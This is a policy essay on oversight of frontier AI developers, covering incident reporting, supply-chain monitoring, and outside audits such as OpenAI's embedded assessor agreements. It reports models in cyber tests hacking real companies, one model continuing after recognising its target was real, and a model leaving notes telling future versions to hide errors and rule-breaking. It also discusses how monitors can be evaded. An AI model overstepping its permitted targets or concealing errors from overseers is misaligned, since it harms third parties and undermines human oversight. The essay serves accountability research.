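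Now suppose the model had used the flaw to hide its actions in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company recognised this on 1 March, it would have to tell New York's office by 4 March and California's by 16 March. The company itself first judges whether the risk has increased enough to require a report. The European code would still not require an incident report unless some serious harm or breach had followed. The public could expect an anonymous entry in the states' yearly reports, probably in 2028.

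So on internal deployment, the two states give their authorities earlier warning than the EU does, but much less evidence.

### Proposals for reporting on internal deployment

None of the three regimes specifies exactly what a report on internal use should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list. It focuses on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. It includes publicly available models that do this work, because they can also damage a training run.

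Their list has four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They acknowledge that disclosure carries risks in each.

On capabilities, developers would explain how their internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on a few tests relevant to automating AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models they use. These figures would show outsiders how quickly AI is advancing inside the company. They could also reveal its research strategy, and news of a sudden shift of computing power towards internal work might push competitors to speed up. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to this worry. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting normalised figures, or telling regulators first and the public after a delay.

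To disclose how they use their models, developers would list the kinds of task the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The list could expose valuable working methods to rivals, so developers would publish only general descriptions and give the details to trusted outsiders. The disclosure could also attract criticism if it showed that much of the models' work went unchecked. Confidentiality cannot remove this risk, because a regulator may object too. But the risk is hardly a reason against disclosure, since one purpose of disclosure is to find such practices.

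The category of safety mitigations covers monitoring, limits on what the models may do, and attempts to defeat these protections. Outside scrutiny can improve the protections. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of the protections could help an attacker, or help a model evade its monitor. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that a company can usually publish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour safely, but should share the specific safeguards that catch violations only through secure channels.

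Governance covers prohibited uses, who has access to the models, how staff report incidents, and how often the company reviews its rules. The risks of disclosing this information come from the incentives it creates. A company may avoid examining itself closely if it would have to publish what it found. It may also point to a competitor with weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues answer that outside reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential, which makes companies less defensive. Confidentiality reduces the first risk, but it also keeps the findings from the public.

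For companies that cannot manage the whole list, they give priority to four items:

- the worrying behaviours the company watches for, and its planned responses
- the main differences in capability between internal and public models
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how

They want a separate report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A report tied to a product launch would miss work that did not lead to a product. Outsiders can notice a missed deadline more easily than a change in use, so the 90-day limit also requires reports from companies that overlook a change or choose not to mention it.

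The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is meant to let a company write one report on internal use that satisfies the rules in California, New York and the EU. Whenever the company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would explain why this is safe, using specific indicators as support. Indicators of threats from the company's own staff would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

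The two proposals complement each other fairly well. A list of facts makes companies easier to compare, and an argument shows whether the facts support the company's decision. Neither solves the problem of verification. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check the report, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, because a false record is dangerous to a company only if the truth is likely to emerge, and it is least likely to emerge when a model is deployed internally.

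### Enforcement so far

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines. It began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, a spokesman said on 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models, and followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

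The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A buyer therefore can't judge how careful a company is by whether it received a request.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if a provider offers commitments in these exchanges to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This could produce firmer commitments than a company would publish on its own.

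The AI Office needs enough experts to judge the answers. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole act. Shortly before the office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Thirty companies' answers about security and testing are a lot for 40 people to read when they also have to review Model Reports and incidents.

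In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A customer or rival who suspects a violation can complain to his office. The state's suit against OpenAI shows that he is willing to take a leading developer to court. New York's act also leaves penalty cases to the state's attorney general and expressly says that it creates no right for private parties to sue.

### Do these laws reward paperwork?

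Critics can object that such laws reward companies for producing documents, whether or not their models are any safer. A developer with an undemanding framework can comply fully, while one that promises more breaks the law if it misses a single test. SB 53 may therefore encourage companies to promise less, or to use phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" that a court would struggle to apply.

Both state laws make a large developer's published statements about safety enforceable. A developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws excuse a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but they don't excuse breaking the framework on those grounds. Before these laws, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment.

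This reply works best for specific promises. If a framework commits a company to finishing certain safeguards before releasing a model above a stated threshold, a prosecutor can compare the test result, the release date and the state of the safeguards. But the company can relax the promise first. It then has 30 days to publish the new text and its justification, so for up to a month outsiders may be relying on a rule the company has already dropped. Zhu also points out that the justification need not list each change.

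A company can also keep more than one document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework's promise about updates follows the wording of SB 53 almost exactly. If a company makes its more ambitious promises only in a voluntary policy, it could argue that they are not part of the framework the law obliges it to follow, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply to them.

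The size of the penalty can determine whether a developer saves money by skipping a testing step. In the earlier illustration, skipping the step would save $20 million, with a 5% chance of detection. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of only $50,000, and even certain detection would leave the developer $19 million better off. With $40 billion in yearly sales, the same developer could face a European fine of up to $1.2 billion, an expected cost of $60 million, which is more than it would save. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which regulators seldom do.

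For a start-up with $200 million in sales, the maximum European penalty is €15 million. The two states would impose no penalty on it for a missing transparency report or incident report. Smaller developers must also publish and report, but the penalty for failing to do so applies only to large developers.

The objection is therefore fairly strong against California's law taken alone. The state's fines are too small to deter a large company that cares only about money, though a developer might lose customers or insurance if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules. The European rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork. Signatories of the code promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the Commission can ask for the evidence and test the model.

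Even a precise promise backed by a large fine cannot be enforced unless someone discovers that the company has broken it. A state prosecutor who receives only the developer's own summaries would need another source, such as an employee, an outside auditor or an incident too public to hide.

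## How supply-chain monitoring works

In supply-chain monitoring, a firm checks the conduct of the firms it buys from or sells to. Suppliers and customers deal with an AI developer all the time, and some of them can ask for evidence that a prosecutor would struggle to get. Clothing and electronics brands have monitored their supply chains for decades, so researchers know a fair amount about what this monitoring finds and misses.

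### From a code of conduct to a lost contract

A retailer that orders shirts from a factory abroad typically takes six steps:

1. It writes a code of conduct with the standards it expects, such as no child labour and no locked fire exits.
2. It puts the code into the purchase contract, so that breaking the code also breaks the contract.
3. It sends the factory a questionnaire about its workers, hours, pay and buildings.
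4. It sends inspectors, or hires an auditing company, to walk through the site, read the payroll and talk to workers.
5. If they find violations, the retailer and the factory agree on a correction plan with deadlines, and the inspectors come back to check.
6. If the factory does not improve, the retailer stops ordering from it.

The threat of the sixth step matters even if the retailer never carries it out, because a factory that expects to keep its orders whatever happens has little reason to pay for a new fire escape.

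Retailers monitor suppliers largely to protect their reputations. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) reports that after the Rana Plaza collapse killed 1,100 workers, journalists, consumers and activists aimed their criticism mainly at the global retailers that had bought from factories in the building. By then thousands of multinationals, including every company in the US Fortune 500, were monitoring suppliers against codes of conduct.

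### What factory inspectors find and miss

Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits from the records of one of the world's largest companies that audit working conditions. The audits took place between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Inspectors used a fixed list of yes-or-no items, such as whether an exit was blocked, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Every factory had at least two audits, so the study could compare different teams at the same factory. Lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, therefore cannot explain the results.

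| Difference between audits | Effect on the violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer (5.9 instead of 6.5) |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (6.2 instead of 6.5) |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, or mixed, instead of all men | 6% more, or 7% more |
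| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

A graduate degree made no clear difference to the number of violations an auditor reported, but auditors with seven extra courses in skills such as spotting a falsified payroll reported about one more. Auditors reported about 10% fewer violations when the factory paid them than when the buyer did, a smaller effect than critics of private auditing might expect.

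These figures compare auditors with one another, so they cannot show what all of them missed. An experiment in Gujarat, India, discussed later, checked auditors' reports against independent measurements. The count also gives a missing first-aid kit the same weight as a locked exit. Auditors also found fewer violations on each successive visit, with nearly three fewer at a factory's fourth audit than at its first. This may be because the factories became safer or because their managers learned what to hide.

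Managers at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, seem to have learned what to hide from auditors. KiK, a German discount chain that bought from the factory, said in *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent auditor had checked it four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". On 20 August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified that the factory met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. On 11 September a fire killed nearly 300 workers, according to *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, the nonprofit that created the standard. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, both clear violations of SA8000, had trapped some of them.

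*Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reported that two inspectors had passed the factory in nine areas, including health and safety. But a former worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour-rights groups, that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. Workers also said they had to lie to foreign buyers' auditors, according to the advocacy group WSR Network.

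Four organisations were also involved in the certification. One owned the standard, a second accredited the certifiers, RINA issued the certificate, and a RINA subcontractor did the audit. A buyer that relied on the certificate was three or four organisations away from anyone who had checked the doors.

### Binding promises and long chains

After Rana Plaza, retailers and trade unions tried a different design in Bangladesh. Under the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, signed in May 2013, more than 200 companies accepted legally binding duties covering about 1,600 factories. Engineers employed by the Accord, not by the factories, inspected each site and published the report and correction plan, naming the factory. Retailers had to help ensure that factories could afford repairs. If a factory refused to make them, every signatory had to stop buying from it. Unions could take a retailer that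 broke its promises to arbitration.

By 2020 the Accord reported that factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards its engineers first found. This figure is self-reported and has no comparison group of similar factories outside the scheme. Still, it is hard to fake repairs such as fire doors when an engineer returns to check them. Retailers also cut off more than a hundred factories, so the threat of losing business was real. Unions had to campaign for ten years before the agreement's successor was extended to Pakistan, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Statement on the twelfth anniversary of the Ali Enterprises fire*.

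American rules on conflict minerals show how quickly information is lost along a supply chain. Since 2014, companies listed in the US have had to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups have profited from mining. A phone maker may be many firms away from the mine, so it sends its suppliers a standard questionnaire, and they send it on to theirs. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that 30% of the companies that filed in 2014 could tell whether their minerals came from those countries. The share rose to 49% a year later and then changed little.

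The companies made the most progress by looking for a bottleneck in the supply chain. Ore from thousands of mines passes through a few hundred smelters, so an industry scheme audits the smelters and shares the results with everyone downstream. AI also has bottlenecks, because a few firms supply the chips, computing power and some of the specialised testing.

### Who can monitor whom in AI

The AI supply chain runs from chip makers to the people who use a finished product.

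| Firm or person | Whom they can check | What they can see | Could they credibly walk away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Cloud providers and developers that buy chips | Quantities, types and delivery addresses; little about use | Only at the cost of some of its largest orders |
| Cloud provider | Developers that rent computing power | Identity, payments and the amount of computing; normally not the models or data | Rarely, since developers are huge customers and the provider may own shares in them |
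| Data or testing contractor | The developer that hires it | Its own part of the work, sometimes including an unreleased model | Hardly, if it has only a few customers |
| Model developer | Its contractors, and the companies that use its models | Contractors' logs and settings, if the contract allows; requests sent to its models | Yes, from most contractors and any single customer |
| Company that builds on a model | The developer | Published documents, the model's behaviour, and anything else it negotiates | Only if another model does the job and the cost of switching is bearable |
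| Final user | The company that sells the product | The product's behaviour | Usually, but users may not know which model is inside |

Companies that build on a developer's models need evidence about its safety practices but can see little of them. Cloud providers and contractors can see more. They are also among the few outsiders who might notice internal deployment, since a model that isn't sold still uses computing power and may still go through outside tests. Google, however, runs its models on its own cloud, so its cloud provider is not an outsider.

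Developers can watch how customers use their models, but they do not always know who those customers are. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*

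### Documents for the firms that build on models

Suppose a company wants to sell software that summarises doctors' notes, and builds it on a large developer's model. The company can test the summaries for medical errors, but it cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. The developer cannot foresee every clinical use.

The EU AI Act gives the software company some rights that do not depend on its bargaining power. The developer must supply documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for the company to meet its own legal duties. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents:

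- the tasks the model is meant for, and the developer's rules on acceptable use
- its release date, licence, architecture and size
- the formats it accepts and produces
- the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product
- the type and origin of the data used in training and testing, and how the developer selected it

Most of this helps an engineer connect the model to other software. The annex doesn't require the developer to give customers the results of dangerous-capability tests or explain how it produced them. The detailed Model Report goes to the AI Office in Brussels. Customers can therefore learn much more about the product than about the developer's conduct from the documents they receive.

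Checks by the software company could even weaken the developer's safety efforts. Fast Company Middle East's article describes a mathematical model of two firms, a developer and a company that adapts its product, that each choose how much to invest in safety. Rules imposed on the adapting company may lead the developer to do less. Suppose, for illustration, that without regulation the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the adapting company contributes 4. A rule then makes the adapting company responsible for a total of at least 9. The developer cuts its contribution to 3, the adapting company raises its contribution to 6, and the product has 9 units of safety instead of 10.

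The result is theoretical and does not measure the effects of any existing law, but buyers should take it seriously because a buyer that tests everything itself and asks the developer for nothing may relieve the developer of work that only the developer can do well. In the same model, well-chosen requirements on both firms could raise safety and, in some settings, leave both better off, because each could count on the other to do its part.

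### Cloud checks, inventories and public contracts

Cloud providers could serve as a checkpoint, much as smelters do in mineral supply chains. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. A California bill that the governor vetoed later that year would have required similar checks on anyone who rented enough computing power to train a very large model.

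A government can use such checks to learn who is training large models and roughly how large those models are, but it learns much less about how careful the developers are. A provider may be able to see that a customer used thousands of chips for three months, but its contract normally bars it from seeing the customer's code and data, so it cannot tell whether any of that time was used for safety tests. A developer would also have good reason to resist giving a provider more access, because the largest providers build competing models.

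Software companies use a component inventory called a "software bill of materials", which lists the pieces of code inside a program. When somebody finds a flaw in one piece, companies that use the program can quickly find out whether they are affected. The AI versions also list the underlying model, its exact version, its licence and its training datasets. If a developer replaced the underlying model, an up-to-date inventory would show the change, but not whether anyone had tested the new model.

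Governments can put these demands into contracts, as California plans to do with its vendor certifications. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to seek AI contracts that let them keep evaluating a product after buying it and protect them from depending on a single vendor. Continued evaluation is of little use to an agency that can't switch vendors, because the vendor can ignore its complaints.

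### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, several developers missed a serious fault at one of their contractors, Irregular, even though contractors should be the easiest firms in the supply chain for them to monitor. Irregular is a start-up that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as trusted by top AI labs. In its exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden information. Irregular had unintentionally left internet access on, and one fictional company shared its name with a real web domain.

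Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 went online during such a test and exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google's head of security engineering said the model stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic also had incidents in Irregular's tests.

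| Party | What it could have seen during the tests | When it learned of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | The network settings and the full logs | Late July, after Anthropic found it |
| Meta and Google | Records of their own models' actions, if they kept them; the settings, if they asked | Late July, from Irregular |
| The companies that the models broke into | Unusual activity on their own systems | When somebody contacted them, at least in two of Anthropic's cases |
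| Customers of Meta and Google | Nothing | 5 August for Meta, 18 September for Google |

Irregular was best placed to see the incidents, but its logs were hard to interpret. A test of hacking skill produces logs full of hacking, so ordinary monitoring software flags actions that the test is meant to elicit. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and Irregular's customers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours.

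A small spot-check would probably have missed the incidents reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

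Trying to open an outside website from the test machine would have revealed the underlying fault, that the machine was online, without anyone having to read the logs. Anthropic concedes that both sides could have checked the internet connections before the tests and monitored the logs as they ran. That July, models also went beyond their permitted targets in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute that deliberately allowed internet access. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one Anthropic case at Irregular from January went unnoticed until August.

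Google and Meta might have found their own cases if they had searched as Anthropic did. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Sharing a supplier made all four developers vulnerable to the same mistake, but it also meant that Anthropic's discovery reached its competitors within days.

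The public had to wait longer. The four companies disclosed separately, from Anthropic on 30 July to Google on 18 September (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular timed its account to follow its customers' statements. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* says that the account did not give the total number of incidents, and that Irregular had declined to say whether there were any beyond those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A bank choosing a developer in August would have known about the incidents at those three companies but not about Google's, which Google had already known about for weeks.

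Constantin sees these events mainly as a failure of supplier management, because a single faulty test environment caused what had looked like four separate escapes. Constantin is right about the cause, but the models' behaviour also mattered. In four of Anthropic's runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept attacking.

The developers had also skipped some of the basic steps that a shirt retailer takes. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each expected the internet connection to work. Meta's spokesman blamed Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. After the accident, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a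 test and incident reporting, the kind of terms set out in a code of conduct and a contract.

Irregular switched off the faulty test and promised to monitor more closely and document each set-up more clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they looked forward to working with it further. When few firms can do the work, a correction plan is probably better than ending the contract, but it is unclear whether any developer would have been willing to end it.

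### Can buyers demand evidence?

Buyers of AI models may have too little bargaining power to demand what a retailer demands of a factory. A retailer can choose among thousands of factories, but only a handful of developers sell leading models. A customer that spends $10 million a year provides 0.025% of the revenue of a developer with $40 billion in annual sales. If the developer refuses to answer the customer's questionnaire, the customer will probably sign the contract anyway.

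There is some evidence against this. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their legal losses without an upper limit, to keep up sales. Business customers were evidently able to get an expensive concession. But an indemnity protects the buyer from its own losses. It gives the buyer no information about how the developer tests its models, and may even make the buyer less curious about that.

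Buyers would have more power together. If 200 customers of that size asked for the same evidence, they would represent $2 billion in sales, or 5% of the developer's revenue. The developer would also have to prepare only one set of answers, so a $20 million audit would cost 1% of what those customers spend. Clothing retailers signed a similar agreement in Bangladesh, where a factory that refused repairs risked losing every signatory's orders. AI buyers have no comparable agreement, and they would find it harder to switch suppliers than clothing retailers do, because the developer has few rivals and those might be no more forthcoming.

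Large buyers such as governments and banks could start by asking a developer which contractors test its models and whether any of them has reported an incident in the past year. These questions take little effort to answer. A bank that asked them under a contract that made a false answer a breach could have learned of Google's incidents in August.

The Irregular cases also show that bargaining power is not enough. Irregular has said that it earns millions of dollars a year, and its customers, which include some of the richest companies in the world, could have insisted on almost any inspection. The fault lasted for months because nobody on either side checked whether the test machines were online.

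## What outside auditors can see and say

An outside auditor could have found the fault at Irregular by trying to open a website from a test machine, but only if its contract let it use one. Developers have so far negotiated most such contracts one at a time, and Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the terms. Two audits of the same company can therefore justify very different conclusions, even if both auditors are honest and competent.

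### The terms of an audit

An audit's scope is the set of questions, models and dates that the auditor may examine. If the scope covers only one week in July, readers can learn nothing about August from a clean report.

An auditor's access determines what evidence they can use. An auditor who receives only a finished model can test its behaviour but cannot find out how the company produced it. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. An auditor needs records such as training data to establish whether the company trained the model to do well on that test.

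Independence is the auditor's freedom from the company's influence. Payment can threaten it, and so can the company's power to choose the auditor, approve its staff, or decline to invite it back. Researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated OpenAI in 2026 acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that contracts use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and that people who move between developers and auditors observe cooling-off periods.

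An auditor's right to publish determines how much of what it learns reaches anyone else. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. Under such terms, readers cannot tell whether published evaluations are typical, because a company could block unflattering ones. A company has less power over the conclusion if it can only redact, particularly if the auditor may explain what difference the redactions made.

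METR used an intermediate arrangement when it reviewed four companies' internal models earlier that year. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose in the public report.

### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The table applies them to an invented claim that a developer finished its cyberattack tests before its staff began using a model. The third column illustrates what each level might mean in practice.

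| Level | How the auditor works | What it could establish about the claim | Status, according to Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at one system | The results the company supplied fit the claim, and the model behaves as they suggest | The peak of current practice; a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the company | Test logs, deployment records and interviews agree on the dates | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
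| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines more of the company | The records are complete, unless the company has made a determined effort to deceive | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | The company did not forge the logs or hand over a different model | Not yet feasible |

The levels make it harder for a company to use the same word for a brief model test and a long examination of its records. Assigning a level still requires judgement, because an audit can have AAL-2 access to one department and AAL-1 access to the rest.

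An AAL-1 audit offers little assurance to someone who thinks a developer may be lying, because the developer would control most of the evidence. Nobody can yet provide the two levels that deal with serious dishonesty. AAL-2 would probably be enough for a hospital that trusts its supplier and mainly fears honest mistakes.

Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, a finding about a monitoring system would lapse when the company replaced the system. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which now do this kind of work, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. This is a reason to check their argument against what auditors have managed to do so far.

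### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations. Their staff are to serve as embedded assessors, meaning outside auditors who work in a developer's offices and systems for an agreed period.

Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), will use its software to watch training runs.

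The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and news reports from Mother Jones and Infobae (*OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026). A dash marks a term missing from these accounts.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
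|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | — | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | — |
| Systems seen | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant code and data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Saved versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Training runs and the internal workings of models |
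| Staff who may be interviewed | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | — | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | — |
| Payment | — | — | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | — |
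| Publication | Two reports | — | One report, on released models only; the full version goes to a board committee | Findings as the work progresses |

Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its pilot with OpenAI. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

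Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish any results about it. The committee will receive those results, so the company's directors will be better informed. But buyers, insurers and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about internal-only models, which are the hardest for them to observe.

METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

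Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. thezvi mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He is still glad that OpenAI is getting the help, and there is nothing wrong with a developer hiring good specialists, but outsiders should not count this as an independent check of the company's claims.

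None of the four engagements tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check that thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closer, since it would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model. Until then, the agreements give deep access to parts of OpenAI's technical work but fall short of AAL-2, which requires examining risks across the whole company.

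### One claim under Apollo's terms

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models attempt subversion, which means undermining the rules and safeguards that keep them, or their successors, under human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's own published finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users.

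Apollo will assess the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use is the hardest for anyone outside OpenAI to check, so it is a good test of what the agreement allows.

Apollo first has to agree with OpenAI on the models and periods it will examine. The claim then covers only those models in those months, rather than all of OpenAI's models. If the agreed period covered four months of a year, and a model made a single attempt at a random time in that year, the attempt would have a two-in-three chance of falling outside the audit.

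Within the agreed period, Apollo can examine OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. A lack of flags is good evidence that no model attempted subversion only if the monitor works. The monitor would not have flagged an attempt that used a flaw like the one METR and Redwood found in it, so Apollo also needs to search unflagged records. Its conclusion about internal use will also depend on whether monitors can detect a model's reasoning about subversion, which Apollo plans to cover in the same report.

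OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable, though Apollo may find it hard to enforce, because OpenAI could have a legitimate security reason to withhold the most unfavourable evidence. For example, a record of a model disabling its monitor would embarrass OpenAI and also show an attacker how to disable the monitor.

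Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true.

| What happens | What Apollo may publish | What readers learn about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo searches the agreed records and finds no attempt | That conclusion, with its methods and limitations | It holds for those models and periods, if the records and the search were good enough |
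| Apollo finds an attempt, and OpenAI redacts the evidence | That it found an attempt, and how the redaction affects readers' ability to assess this | It is false, if they trust Apollo, but they cannot judge how serious the attempt was |
| An employee describes an attempt, and Apollo finds it in the records | The attempt, as Apollo's own finding | It is false |
| An employee describes an attempt, and OpenAI attests to it | The attempt, citing the attestation | It is false, by OpenAI's own admission |
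| An employee describes an attempt, OpenAI declines to attest, and the records are out of reach | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits the conclusion | It remains unsettled |

A redaction therefore leaves the conclusion in place and removes the reader's means of checking it. A refused attestation can remove the conclusion itself.

Readers may still learn something from a refusal. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model attempted subversion. They also expect OpenAI to decline a relevant attestation 80% of the time if the model did, and 20% of the time if it did not. A refusal should raise their estimate to 50%. But if cautious lawyers would lead OpenAI to decline 60% of the time even with nothing to hide, a refusal should raise the estimate only to 25%. Readers may learn almost nothing from the refusals of a company that often refuses for ordinary reasons.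 Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined.

### The pledge of employee-level access

Many AI safety researchers said the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

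That rule discourages the employees an auditor would most like to hear from, because someone worried about a safety problem may not want to explain it with the company listening. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

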